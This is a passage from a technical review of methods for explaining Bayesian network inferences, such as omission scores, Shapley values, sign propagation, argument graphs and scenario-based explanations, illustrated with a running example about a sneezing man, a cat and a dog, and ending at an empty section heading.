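INSITE, a program that Henri Suermondt developed at Stanford, starts with all the evidence and removes findings. In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper had in mind a user surprised by a network's result, perhaps because some findings conflict or because there are too many to combine mentally. Such a user might reasonably ask how the result would change if a particular finding were missing.

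INSITE measures the change by cross-entropy, which many researchers now call Kullback–Leibler divergence. If E is the complete evidence and F is the part removed, the cost of omitting F is

Σ P(d | E) log [P(d | E) / P(d | E without F)],

where the sum runs over the possible states d of the target. For the barking, the cost is 0.448 × log(0.448 / 0.267) + 0.552 × log(0.552 / 0.733), or about 0.033 with logarithms to base 10.

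| Omitted | Probability of a cold without it | Effect of including it, in points | Cost of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 0.08 | +36.8 | 0.213 |
| Paw marks | 0.52 | −7.5 | 0.005 |
| Barking | 0.27 | +18.1 | 0.033 |
| Paw marks and barking | 0.52 | −7.5 | 0.005 |

Cross-entropy covers all the states of the target at once, so the user doesn't have to pick two hypotheses to compare, as a weight of evidence requires. This helps when a patient may have any of several diseases. But cross-entropy has no sign, so INSITE checks the direction of each finding's effect separately. A finding supports the result if removing it moves the target the same way as removing all the evidence would. Otherwise, the finding conflicts with the result. The sneezing and the barking support the rise in the probability that Harry has a cold, and the paw marks conflict with it.

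A long list of findings with small effects would explain little, so INSITE applies a threshold. The user states the largest change in the posterior that is too small to matter, and the program converts this into a cost. A set of findings is sufficient if the cost of omitting all the others is no more than the threshold. A finding is crucial if it belongs to every sufficient set for which the cost of omitting the set itself is above the threshold.

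Suppose Harry doesn't care about changes of less than ten points, which puts the threshold at about 0.009. The sneezing is then crucial, and it is also sufficient on its own, since it leads to 0.52. But the sneezing and the paw marks together are not sufficient, because they lead to 0.27. Adding a true and relevant finding has made the explanation worse. The sneezing alone comes close to the right answer only because the paw marks and the barking nearly cancel out.

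INSITE can detect this only by trying every subset of the findings, and each extra finding doubles the number of subsets. If the search would take too long, INSITE tests the findings one at a time. In Harry's case, this shorter test would keep the sneezing and the barking, because omitting either one changes the belief by more than the threshold, and drop the paw marks. INSITE then checks whether the dropped findings matter much jointly, and this selection passes. The resulting explanation would be absurd, because it would present a barking dog as evidence for a cold while leaving out the paw marks, without which the barking is irrelevant.

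Omission also fails when two findings are redundant. Suppose Harry sees the dog as well as hearing it bark. In the sneeze network only a dog can bark, so either finding proves that there is a dog. Omitting only one changes nothing, so each gets a contribution of zero, although together they raise the probability of a cold by 18 points. A program has to omit both at once to detect their effect.

Šutovský reports that Chajewska and Draper objected in 1998 that cross-entropy is not a true distance, since exchanging the two distributions changes the result, and that INSITE doesn't compare the probability an explanation produces with the prior. They preferred to measure the fraction of the total change that the selected findings account for. One of their formulas divides the gap between the explanation's probability and the posterior by the gap between the prior and the posterior, then subtracts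 the result from 1. By this measure, the sneezing alone accounts for 80 percent of the change in the probability that Harry has a cold, while the sneezing and the paw marks together account for 51 percent. These percentages are easier to interpret than a cross-entropy of 0.005, but the explanation that leaves out the two findings that nearly cancel still scores higher.

Kyrimi and colleagues add that cross-entropy is undefined when it involves dividing by zero. This seems a minor problem for INSITE's omission scores. If a state of the target has zero probability given some of the findings, it also has zero probability given all of them, and by the usual convention it adds nothing to the sum. Kyrimi and colleagues' program keeps INSITE's omission method but uses the Hellinger distance, which is symmetrical and never infinite. This distance would rank Harry's findings in the same order.

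In the main example, the program predicts whether an injured patient will develop coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot. It reports that the patient is 8.7 times as likely to develop it as an average trauma patient. It attributes this to findings such as blood in the chest and a high-energy injury, and lists the absence of a pelvic fracture among the findings that point against coagulopathy. Clinicians can use a list like this to check whether something is missing from the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show which findings matter only in combination.

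### Averaging over the orders

If there is no reason to prefer one order of adding the findings, one can average each finding's effect over all orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average, now called a Shapley value, in 1953 as a way to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. SHAP, a widely used program for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, applies the idea to a model's inputs. In a Bayesian network, the "winnings" of a set of findings can be the change they produce in the target when the network has no other evidence.

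For Harry, averaging over the six orders gives +37.5 points for the sneezing, −6.7 for the paw marks and +6.0 for the barking. These add up to 36.8 points and don't depend on the order in which the findings are typed in. Two findings that play the same role get equal credit, so seeing the dog and hearing it bark would no longer both get zero. This is the best available method for dividing a total fairly among findings.

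But +6.0 is an average over six orders. Barking adds nothing to Harry's belief in four of them and 18.1 points in the other two. It matters a good deal if there are unexplained paw marks and not at all otherwise. Someone who reads only "+6.0" would reasonably think that a dog's bark is weak evidence for a cold, and might apply this to other people who sneeze near a dog.

Shapley values also depend on how one divides up the evidence. When Harry both sees and hears the dog, each finding gets 1.5 points, so the dog's total share falls from 6.0 points to 3.0, even though the second finding changed the probability of neither a dog nor a cold. The dog gets less credit because, in more possible orders, one of the two findings comes too late or too early to make a difference. An overseer who compares contributions across cases could mistake this for a change in how the network treats dogs.

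The choice of scale matters here too. Averaging weights of evidence instead of percentage points gives +0.98 for the sneezing, −0.12 for the paw marks and +0.12 for the barking. On this scale the paw marks and the barking look almost equal and opposite, which again hides that the barking affects the belief by weakening the evidence from the paw marks.

### Each finding given everything else

*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) returns to omission but reports more than a single number. It defines a finding's contribution as the difference, in percentage points, that the finding makes to the target's probability given all the other findings. The explanation begins with the combined effect of all the findings and then lists the separate contributions, largest first. So far the calculation is the same as in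 the omission table, which gives +36.8 for the sneezing, +18.1 for the barking and −7.5 for the paw marks.

Their addition deals with interactions between findings. Whenever other findings substantially change a finding's contribution, the explanation gives the finding's effect without them, describes how they change the situation, and then gives its effect with them. In one of their examples, a fictitious skin condition and a genetic mutation can each cause peeling. The explanation first gives how much the peeling would raise the probability of the skin condition if nobody knew about the mutation, then introduces the mutation, and then gives the peeling's actual contribution.

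For Harry's dog, such an explanation might read: "The paw marks suggest a cat, which could explain the sneezing. Given the paw marks, the barking raises the probability of a cold by 18 points, because a dog could have made the marks. Without the paw marks, the barking would not affect the probability of a cold." This is longer than "+6.0", but Harry could use it to predict what would happen if the paw marks turned out to be old stains. It also fixes the problem that arises when he both sees and hears the dog, since the explanation can include the fact that either finding would have contributed 18 points without the other.

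The list of contributions can still mislead a reader who adds them up. The three numbers sum to 47.4 points, but the actual rise is 36.8. The sneezing is credited with the entire rise, because without it neither of the other findings would have any effect, and the barking is credited with another 18 points. Each number measures how much the result would change if that one finding were missing, so a program that prints them next to the total should warn the reader that they are not shares of it.

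Percentage points also make a large relative change in a small risk look minor, as with the dam failure, so for rare but serious outcomes the list should show weights or ratios as well.

The harder limit is the number of interactions. Nyberg and colleagues tried out their explanations on users with networks of only a few variables, and they consider the method well suited only to small networks. With nine findings, there are 36 pairs that might interact. Checking pairs is not enough for Harry, because the barking has an effect only when combined with both the sneezing and the paw marks, and nine findings form 84 groups of three. A program could report only the largest interactions, but it would have to search for them first.

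A user who knows about an interaction may still wonder what a dog has to do with a cold. *A framework to explain Bayesian models* similarly argues that SHAP and other general methods are good at choosing the evidence that matters most and describing its effect, but can't explain how information travels through the network from a finding to the target.

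## By what route did the evidence reach the conclusion?

The people who thought aloud about Harry's cold used two strategies, as Henrion and Druzdzel report from Druzdzel's 1989 analysis of the recordings. One was to pass belief from event to event, reasoning that the barking means there is a dog, the dog explains the paw marks, a cat is therefore less likely, and so on until they reached the cold. The other, more common strategy was to build whole stories, such as one with a cold and a dog but no cat, and compare how plausible they were. Henrion and Druzdzel turned each strategy into a method of explanation. The first, qualitative belief propagation, traces the route from a finding to the target and shows whether each event along the way becomes more or less likely.

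### Signs along a chain

The method first gives each arrow a sign, an idea from earlier work by Michael Wellman. An arrow from A to B is positive if A being true never makes B less likely, whatever the states of B's other parents, and negative if it never makes B more likely. If the direction depends on the other parents, the sign is unknown. All six arrows in the sneeze network are positive.

A sign holds in both directions, so if a cat makes an allergy more likely, an allergy also makes a cat more likely. The program multiplies the signs along a chain to find the effect of one variable on another, so two negative links make a positive effect.

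Multiplying the arrows' signs gives the wrong answer where two arrows meet at a common effect. A dog explains away the cat, making it less likely, but only once Harry has seen the paw marks. Multiplying the signs would make the cat more likely, because both animals have positive arrows to the marks. The program therefore treats two causes as directly linked when someone has observed their effect, and takes the sign of that link from the condition for explaining away.

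The condition is easiest to derive from odds. Once Harry sneezes, the odds of a cold are multiplied by how much likelier the sneezing is with a cold than without one. If he is having an allergy attack, that ratio is 0.99 / 0.9, or 1.1. If he isn't, it is 0.9 / 0, which is infinite, because only a cold could have made him sneeze. News of an allergy lowers the odds of a cold whenever the ratio with an allergy is the smaller one:

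P(effect | both) / P(effect | allergy only) < P(effect | cold only) / P(effect | neither).

Multiplying out gives the condition from the start of the report, which holds for the sneezing. It also holds for the paw marks, where the causes are the cat and the dog, and the two sides are 0.775 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. Both links are therefore negative.

*Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) defines the condition separately for each outcome of the effect, because the sign can change with what Harry observes. If he finds no paw marks, the two sides of the condition are 0.225 × 0.9 and 0.45 × 0.45. Both equal 0.2025, so the presence of a dog doesn't change the probability of a cat. The same is true of any noisy-OR when the effect is absent, because the causes fail independently.

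With these signs, a program can trace the route from the barking to the cold in four steps. The last column shows the probabilities from the network, which the method does not use.

| Step | Sign | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The barking is evidence for a dog | + | Dog: 0.18 to 1.00 |
| The dog helps explain the paw marks, which weakens the evidence for a cat | − | Cat: 0.82 to 0.62 |
| With a cat less likely, an allergy is less likely | + | Allergy: 0.80 to 0.60 |
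| With an allergy less likely, the sneezing is stronger evidence for a cold | − | Cold: 0.27 to 0.45 |

The two negative signs cancel, so the barking makes a cold more likely. Harry can check each step against what he knows. If he is allergic to dogs as well as cats, he will notice at the third step that this is missing from the network, which he could not have learned from a contribution of 18 points. But the signs don't show the size of the effect, so the trace would be the same if the barking had raised the probability of a cold from 0.27 to 0.28.

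### When two chains disagree

Henrion and Druzdzel's first version worked only for networks with a single route between any two variables. Their later algorithm, summarised in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1999), also handles networks with several. Every variable starts with the sign 0, and the newly observed one gets a plus if it is true or a minus if it is false. It then sends each neighbour a message, which is its own sign multiplied by the sign of the link. The neighbour adds the message to its current sign and, if that changes the sign, sends messages to its own neighbours. Two pluses add to a plus, but a plus and a minus add to "?", meaning unknown. A variable can change sign at most twice, from 0 to plus or minus and then to "?", so the process ends quickly even in a large network.

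Question marks are common in practice, because real causes often make an effect more likely in one way and less likely in another. In Renooij and van der Gaag's example, antibiotics can cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, so this chain has a negative sign. They can also disturb gut bacteria, which causes diarrhoea, so the other chain has a positive sign. The algorithm cannot determine whether the antibiotics make diarrhoea more or less likely, so diarrhoea gets a question mark. Any variable that depends only on the diarrhoea then gets one as well.

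Renooij and van der Gaag address this by dividing the arrows into strong and weak ones. They call an arrow strong if it changes the probability of its effect by at least some cut-off, here 0.30. Both arrows in the typhoid chain are strong, and both in the bacteria chain are weak. The typhoid chain therefore lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the bacteria chain raises it by at most 0.09, so together they cannot raise it. If each chain had one strong and one weak arrow, the sign of the overall effect would still be unknown.

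The remedy is most useful when experts can supply signs but not probabilities. A program that explains a complete Bayesian network already has the numbers, so it can calculate the overall direction of the effect and use the signs only to describe the routes. It could then report that antibiotics reduce the risk of diarrhoea because the benefit of curing typhoid outweighs the harm to the gut bacteria. This is a better explanation than a question mark or the overall direction alone, because a physician who knows that the patient has no typhoid can see that the benefit doesn't apply.

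### Choosing which chains to show

A large network can have far too many chains to describe. Šutovský describes how INSITE, the program that measures each finding's influence by leaving it out, selects chains in stages, starting with the tests that need the least computation. It first uses only the graph to discard variables that cannot affect the target given the evidence, or that lie on no chain between an important finding and the target. It then compares each remaining variable's probability before and after the evidence. If the evidence has hardly changed the probability of one variable in a chain, little influence can have passed through that variable, so INSITE drops the whole chain. It exempts common effects such as the paw marks, which can link their causes however little their own probability has changed.

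In the last stage, INSITE removes one arrow at a time and recalculates the target's probability. It keeps the arrow if removing it changes the posterior by more than the user's threshold but leaves the prior about the same. If the prior changes too, the result is hard to interpret, because the arrow affected the target even before the evidence was entered.

This test can cut a chain in the middle. Suppose again that Harry doesn't care about changes of less than ten points, and that removing an arrow means averaging over the states of the parent. Without the arrow from the dog to the paw marks, the barking has no effect and the probability of a cold is 0.27 instead of 0.45, so INSITE keeps that arrow. Without the arrow from the cat to the allergy, neither the paw marks nor the barking has any effect. Those two effects nearly cancel, so losing both only raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.52.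 Because that change is less than ten points, INSITE drops the arrow, and with it the only route from the barking to the cold.

BANTER, the program for training physicians, searches for chains from each important finding separately. As Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn explain in *BANTER* (1997), it follows every path that the evidence leaves open, up to a maximum length, and scores each path by its weakest link. For every variable N on the path, it calculates the impact of the finding e,

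Σ |log [P(n | e) / P(n)]|,

where the sum runs over the states n of the variable. The smallest impact on the path is the path's strength. BANTER shows at most five paths for each finding, choosing the strongest and, among equally strong ones, the shortest.

In one example, a 41-year-old woman has acute abdominal pain, and the probability that she has gallstones rises from 0.128 to 0.227. BANTER lists two important findings, her age and "guarding", a tensing of the abdominal muscles. For the second, it prints "GUARDING is caused by CHOLECYSTITIS, which is caused by GALLSTONES", where cholecystitis is inflammation of the gallbladder. Whoever sets up the program writes two phrases for each kind of arrow, one for each direction, and BANTER joins these phrases into sentences like this one.

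The result is easy to read when every step supports the next, but it would mislead Harry if he had sneezed and asked what looking for paw marks could show. BANTER explains tests with the same phrases, so it might tell him that paw marks are caused by a cat, which causes an allergy, which causes sneezing, which is caused by a cold. Every clause is true, but the sentence sounds like an argument for a cold. Paw marks are evidence against a cold because the allergy is a competing explanation for the sneezing. BANTER's phrases describe only the network's arrows, so they leave out this competition.

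BANTER would miss the barking, because it scores each finding on its own and the barking alone does not change the belief in a cold. Haddawy and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses findings that matter only in combination with others, and that INSITE's method can detect them.

### Building an argument back from the target

A chain starts from one finding, but a conclusion usually rests on several. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks using Argumentation*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues combine the findings into one argument, where each step can have several premises. They first draw a "support graph", starting from the target. A variable can receive support from its parents, its children and its children's other parents. In Harry's case, the sneezing and the allergy support the cold, the cat supports the allergy, the paw marks and the dog support the cat, and the barking supports the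 dog.

Each entry in the support graph has a list of variables that may not appear further back. This list prevents circular reasoning and the mistake of multiplying signs through a common effect. For example, the allergy may not support the cold through the sneezing, because this would treat an allergy as evidence for a cold. It has to support the cold directly, as a rival cause.

The support graph doesn't depend on the findings, so a program can build it once and reuse it for every patient or court case. Reversing an arrow in the network also leaves the graph unchanged, as long as the network's independence assumptions stay the same. This is useful because readers tend to take every arrow for a cause, even where its direction was arbitrary. Each variable appears once in the graph if the network has only one route between any two variables, but otherwise a variable can appear many times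 and the graph may become very large.

The program turns the graph into an argument by entering the findings and working towards the target. At each step, it concludes that the variable has whichever value is most probable given the findings used so far. An argument that uses more of the findings defeats one that uses fewer, so nobody can strengthen a case by leaving out a finding that counts against it.

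Timmer and colleagues apply this to a criminal case. A psychologist's report suggests that the suspect had a motive, and the motive and a DNA match together show that he committed the crime. Finding out that he has an identical twin would undercut the argument from the DNA. But by their own tables, the report raises the probability of a motive only from 0.05 to 0.24, so applying their rule should lead to the conclusion that he had no motive, not that he had one, as their diagram shows.

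For Harry, the rule produces an argument with an impossible conclusion. The barking shows that there is a dog. The probability of a cat given the dog and the paw marks is 0.14, so there is no cat, and therefore no allergy. Harry is sneezing without an allergy, but the probability of a cold given all three findings is 0.45, so he has no cold either. Yet in this network nobody can sneeze without a cold or an allergy. The argument fails because each step rounds a probability to true or false and passes on only the rounded value. An explanation of a change in belief has to track the change in probability, even when the likelier value stays the same.

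### Which findings belong in one argument?

Sevilla (2021) objects in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* that support graphs do not separate the effects of different premises. If a step has four premises, the user can't tell which ones matter or whether they depend on one another. Sevilla's alternative, the factor argument, is a set of routes from one or more findings to the target, with a strength for every step.

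The main example is ASIA, a small network about chest disease. Tuberculosis and lung cancer are its two causes of an abnormal X-ray, and an intermediate variable, "tuberculosis or cancer", is true if the patient has either. The patient's X-ray is abnormal, tests have ruled out tuberculosis, and the target is lung cancer.

For each step, the program takes the table that connects the premises to the next variable, multiplies it by the evidence for the premises, and adds up the results for each state of that variable. It then divides by the table's result with no evidence. An abnormal X-ray has a probability of 0.98 if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer and 0.05 otherwise, so the evidence for "tuberculosis or cancer" is 0.98 to 0.05, or 19.6 to 1. With tuberculosis ruled out, only cancer can make that variable true, so the evidence for cancer is also 19.6 to 1. The strength of the argument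 is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 2.98. The program labels both steps strong inferences and prints that the abnormal X-ray is evidence of a lung disease, which in a patient without tuberculosis is evidence of lung cancer.

Sevilla decides whether two findings belong in one argument by comparing their joint effect with the product of their separate effects. If the logarithms differ by more than a threshold (0.5 in most of the examples), the program presents the findings together. By this method, the X-ray alone favours cancer by 1.9 to 1, and the absence of tuberculosis alone has no effect. The product is 1.9, far below the joint effect of 19.6, so the program puts the two findings in one argument. If the patient also has bronchitis, the program adds a separate argument that bronchitis suggests the patient smokes and that smoking causes lung cancer.

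The same test applies when a single finding affects the conclusion by two routes, which a score for the finding cannot separate. Bronchitis directly causes shortness of breath. It also suggests that the patient smokes, which makes cancer more likely, and cancer can cause shortness of breath too. The joint effect of these routes differs from the product of their separate effects by at most 0.03, so the program can describe them one at a time.

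A full search would have to consider every combination of routes. For ALARM, a network of 37 variables for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, Sevilla had to limit how long the routes could be and how many could be combined.

Sevilla's test checks for the right thing, but its measure of strength can be wrong. The calculation uses only the probability tables along the route, so it treats an unobserved disease as if it had a 50 percent chance of being present. In ASIA, only about 1 percent of patients have tuberculosis. Under the network's actual probabilities, an abnormal X-ray is therefore 16 times as likely with lung cancer as without it, and ruling out tuberculosis raises this only to about 20, so the two findings hardly interact. They would interact strongly if the patient did have tuberculosis, because the X-ray would then be no evidence for cancer.

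In Harry's case, the method makes the opposite error. It puts the joint effect of the three findings at 1.9 to 1 in favour of a cold, and the product of their separate effects at 2.1 to 1. The logarithms differ by only 0.12, so the program would list the barking separately and give it a strength of zero. But in the network, the barking more than doubles the odds of a cold once Harry has sneezed and seen the paw marks. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) call the definition "purely heuristic". For small networks, it would be safer to use the network's exact probabilities to test for interactions, and to use factor arguments only to describe the routes.

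### Drawing the route

A program can also show the route on the network's graph. The simplest displays draw a bar for the probability of each state of each variable, and the bars grow or shrink as the user enters findings. Elvira, a program from several Spanish universities, can keep several sets of findings and show their bars together. According to Lacave and Díez, it also colours each variable by whether its probability has risen or fallen since an earlier set. If Harry saved his findings before and after adding the barking, the dog and the cold would have one colour, and the cat and the allergy another.

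Elvira colours the arrows too, but by their signs. An arrow's sign comes from the tables, so it stays the same whatever the evidence. GeNIe, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, also varies an arrow's thickness with the strength of the relation between the two variables.

Madigan, Mosurski and Almond, who extended the balance sheet, drew evidence as a flow through channels between variables. The width of a channel shows how much weight of evidence the next variable would receive if the user knew the previous one for certain. A coloured band inside the channel shows how much weight the next variable does receive, with blue for evidence that it is true and red for evidence that it is false. Suppose Harry sees the paw marks before he has sneezed. Seeing a cat would give an allergy a weight of 1.66, but the paw marks give it only 0.57, so the band would fill about a third of the channel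 between the cat and the allergy. Harry could see from the unfilled part that it would be worth looking for the cat.

The channels work only if there is a single route from each finding to the target. If there are several, a program has to merge variables until only one route remains, and the merged variables may be harder to understand than the originals.

A graph shows several routes at once, including where they separate and rejoin, while text describes them one after another. The graph also shows which variables have no arrow between them. "Smoking causes shortness of breath" could mean a direct effect or one that passes through bronchitis, and the graph shows which.

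Pictures are worse at showing why belief moved. In a coloured sneeze network, the dog becomes more likely and the cat less likely, but nothing in the drawing explains why, since both have positive arrows to the paw marks and the paw marks haven't changed. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2000) adds a line between two causes once someone has observed their common effect. Borrowing that convention would improve the drawing, because a red line between the dog and the cat would at least show that they compete. An animation could also light up the variables in order, from the barking to the cold. Harry would still need a sentence to learn that a dog could have made the marks, or that without the marks the barking would not matter.

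In INSITE, Suermondt and Cooper combined the two forms by making the graph the main display and putting generated text in a separate window for details such as the steps in a chain. This suits networks that fit on a screen. Larger graphs are hard to read, so GeNIe lets users collapse a group of variables into a single symbol, which also hides any part of the route that runs through the group.

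## Can a few stories stand in for the whole calculation?

Henrion and Druzdzel based their second method of explanation on the whole stories people compared when they thought aloud about Harry's cold. They called such a story a scenario. Each scenario assigns a value to every relevant variable, fits the evidence, and links causes to effects. The probabilities of all the scenarios that include a cold add up to the exact posterior probability of a cold, but there are usually too many scenarios to read, so the method relies on a few of them having most of the probability.

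### How QIQ compares stories

Suppose Harry's sneezing is the only evidence so far, and he asks QIQ why a cold is now so likely. QIQ first drops the variables that cannot affect the answer, which at this point are the dog, the paw marks and the barking. The cold, the cat and the allergy have eight combinations of values. Four are impossible, because an allergy attack requires a cat and the sneezing requires a cold or an allergy.

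QIQ multiplies the table entries for each remaining scenario. For a cold without a cat or an allergy, this gives 0.08 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.0648. The four products add up to 0.1388, so this scenario has a probability of 0.0648 / 0.1388, or 0.47.

| Scenario | Probability | In QIQ's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat, no allergy | 0.47 | Listed under "cold" |
| Cold, cat, allergy | 0.05 | Grouped with "other" |
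| Cold, cat, no allergy | 0.01 | Grouped with "other" |
| No cold, cat, allergy | 0.48 | Listed under "no cold" |

QIQ then splits the scenarios into those with a cold and those without. On each side, it describes every scenario that makes up more than 10 percent of the side's probability and groups the rest, which should total less than 15 percent. Here the grouped scenarios with a cold have a probability of 0.06. Adding the 0.47 gives 0.52 for a cold, allowing for rounding.

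Within each scenario, QIQ puts causes before effects and joins them with phrases such as "cat causing allergy". If an event is surprising given what came before, QIQ introduces it with "but", as when there is a cat but no allergy.

Finally, QIQ compares the main scenarios by the events that differ between them, because people find this easier than judging the probability of a whole scenario. By default, it mentions an event only if its probabilities in the two scenarios differ by a factor of more than 1.2.

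| Event | Cold, no cat | No cold, cat, allergy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold or no cold | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.087 |
| No cat or cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| No allergy or allergy | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Sneezing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Product | 0.0648 | 0.0662 | 0.98 |

The printed explanation gives the first two contrasts, which nearly balance because colds and cats are both rare. It leaves out the allergy, although its value of 1.25 is above the threshold.

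QIQ's explanation leaves out something more serious after Harry has seen the paw marks and heard the dog. The scenario with a cold and no cat now has a probability of 0.38, and the one with a cat, an allergy and no cold has 0.55. QIQ prints the same two contrasts as before to explain why the first scenario is "somewhat less likely", but those contrasts haven't changed. The balance has shifted because paw marks are more likely with both animals than with a dog alone, and the explanation omits this. QIQ should include the findings among the events it compares.

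Scenarios do have one advantage over the first version of the sign method, which worked only if there was a single route between any two variables. A scenario gives every relevant variable a value, so its probability is a simple product even if the network has loops. In the antibiotics and diarrhoea example, each scenario would include what happened on both routes, so there would be no question mark.

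### The best story on its own

A program could shorten the explanation further by giving only the most probable explanation, the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables. In 1988, Judea Pearl published a method for finding it. Lacave and Díez point out that this method can find only the two best combinations, and they consider it adequate only when those two are much more probable than the others.

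When Harry has only sneezed, the best story is one in which he has no cold, although he is slightly more likely than not to have one. The contradiction can be much larger. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) gives an example in which Mr Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. If he is healthy, he goes hiking on his holiday with probability 0.9, and if he is ill, he stays at home with probability 0.8. He survives the holiday with probability 0.99 if he is healthy, 0.9 if he is ill and stays at home, and 0.1 if he is ill and goes hiking.

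Given that Mr Smith survives, the most probable story is that he was healthy and went hiking, with a probability of 0.76. If the modeller replaces "hiking" with 100 equally likely trails, that story splits into 100 stories, each with a probability below 0.01. The most probable story is then that he was ill and stayed at home, at 0.15, even though the network still gives a probability of 0.84 that he was healthy.

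QIQ's total for "healthy" would still be right, but its explanation would be unreadable because it would have to describe 84 separate trails to keep the unnamed scenarios below 15 percent of that total. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest merging linked variables, such as the cat and the allergy. Merging the trails would solve the problem here.

Adding variables that are irrelevant to the target can also change which explanation is most probable. If Harry has only sneezed, the dog, the paw marks and the barking have no bearing on whether he has a cold, but the most probable explanation has to include them.

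| Variables in the story | Best story with a cold | Best story without a cold |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, cat, allergy | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| The same, with dog, paw marks and barking | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The best story now includes a cold, although the probability of a cold is still 0.52. A house without animals probably has no paw marks, so the first story keeps most of its probability. A house with a cat may or may not have them, so the second story's probability is divided almost equally between a story with paw marks and one without.

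A story's probability can only stay the same or fall as variables are added. If a network gains 30 independent variables, each 90 percent likely to be normal, the story in which all 30 are normal has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. Someone who sees only that number can't tell whether the story is much more likely than the alternatives or one of many with similar probabilities.

### Keeping only the relevant details

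People do not want every detail anyway. Renooij, in *Surfing the waves of explanation*, cites a review by Tim Miller which found that people pick one or two relevant causes, and that the likeliest explanation is not always the best one. Yuan and colleagues' method, most relevant explanation, allows a story to leave out any of the variables. It picks the story x with the highest generalised Bayes factor for the evidence e:

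GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x).

The logarithm of this ratio is Good's weight of evidence, applied to a whole story. Irrelevant details lower a story's score. Naming the trail that a healthy Mr Smith took doesn't make his survival any more probable. But it moves the cases in which he was healthy and took one of the other 99 trails into "not x". He was just as likely to survive in those cases, so the denominator rises. The story that he was healthy scores 0.99 / 0.74, or 1.34, however many trails there are, and no other story scores higher.

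For Harry's sneezing, "cold" and "allergy" tie at 12.6, while "cold and no cat" scores 11.3. The method therefore returns the two competing causes and leaves out the rest. Derks and de Waal find a similar simplification in the ASIA network. For a patient who is short of breath, the most probable explanation includes smoking, the X-ray and whether the patient has visited Asia. The most relevant explanation is bronchitis alone, with a score of 6.1.

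The main example in Yuan and colleagues is a circuit that should block a current but doesn't. The current can pass if gate A is defective, if B and C both are, or if B and D both are. The most likely statement about any single gate is that D works, with a probability of 0.70, but that doesn't explain why the current passes. The method scores "B and C are defective" at 42.6, "A is defective" at 39.4 and "B and D are defective" at 35.9. To avoid near-duplicates, it removes any story that adds details to another without raising the score, and any story whose score rises when details are added. The method also captures explaining away, since the score for "A is defective" falls to 1.03 once B and C are known to be defective.

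The score measures how much the evidence has raised a story's odds, so a story with a high score can still be less likely than not. The one about B and C has a posterior of only about 0.39. The method can also choose a story that leaves some of the evidence unexplained. With all three of Harry's findings, "there is a dog" has an infinite score, since the barking would be impossible without one. It therefore scores higher than every story that also accounts for the sneezing. To get a useful answer, the modeller would have to exclude the dog from the variables allowed in an explanation. "Allergy" would then have the highest score, 17.6, against 9.3 for "cold". Harry would still need the posterior to know how likely his cold is.

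### Stories in court

A set of values can fit the evidence without making a good story. Vlek, Prakken and colleagues object in *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios* (2016) that Druzdzel's definition would accept "Jane had no knife, Jane did not stab Mark, Mark died". They want scenarios that judges and jurors can assess like any other account of a crime. Following the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, they require a good story to be complete, consistent and plausible. A complete murder story, for example, has a motive, an opportunity, a killing and a death.

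In their method, the modeller adds a variable for each story, with arrows to all its events. If the story is true, every event in it is true with probability 1. Evidence for one event therefore supports the whole story and, through it, the other events. The explanation tells each story in words, gives its prior and posterior probabilities, and describes how strongly each piece of evidence supports it. It also lists implausible events (those with a probability of 0.01 or less given what came before) and notes which have no supporting evidence. In a fictional case, the story that Jane stabbed Mark has a posterior probability of 0.97. The rival story, that she dropped the knife and he fell on it, has a posterior of 0.01, and the explanation flags the fall as a gap in the evidence.

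They tested the method on a Dutch case in which a court had convicted a man, here called Adam, of helping to move Chris's body after Bert had killed him. Adam's DNA was on the body.

| Story | Probability of the DNA match | Posterior of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Adam helped Bert move the body | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Bert moved it alone, and the DNA came from a couch | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Bert moved it alone, in a blanket Adam had used | 0.9 | 0.29 |

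The appeal court considered the blanket and acquitted Adam. A posterior of 0.53 fits that decision because it leaves a great deal of doubt. But this is weak support for the method, since Vlek and colleagues chose the probabilities for the DNA match to reflect the appeal court's reasoning. They also gave each story a prior of 0.001 for lack of better information. The evidence made the three stories about 530, 118 and 291 times as probable, but all three count as "strong evidence to support" on their verbal scale, so a juror who read only the words would miss the difference.

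The researchers have not tested the explanations on judges or jurors. Vlek (2016) argues in *When stories and numbers meet in court* that scenarios are good for conveying what a network contains as a whole, but less suitable for reporting chains of reasoning. Vlek also argues that a network can help keep a court from choosing a good story over a true one, but compares using a network for this to cracking a nut with a sledgehammer.

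The three posteriors add up to 0.94. The remaining 0.06 covers everything else that might have happened, which is hard to model. *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios* compares networks with simulated crimes, where the true frequencies are known, and finds that hand-built scenario networks match those frequencies for most combinations of evidence. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks*, used a simulation to compare four ways of building such networks. All four worked well when the network included every possible scenario, but some gave wrong posteriors when it did not. The method that defines a scenario simply as a conjunction of events worked well in both cases.

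### How stories can mislead

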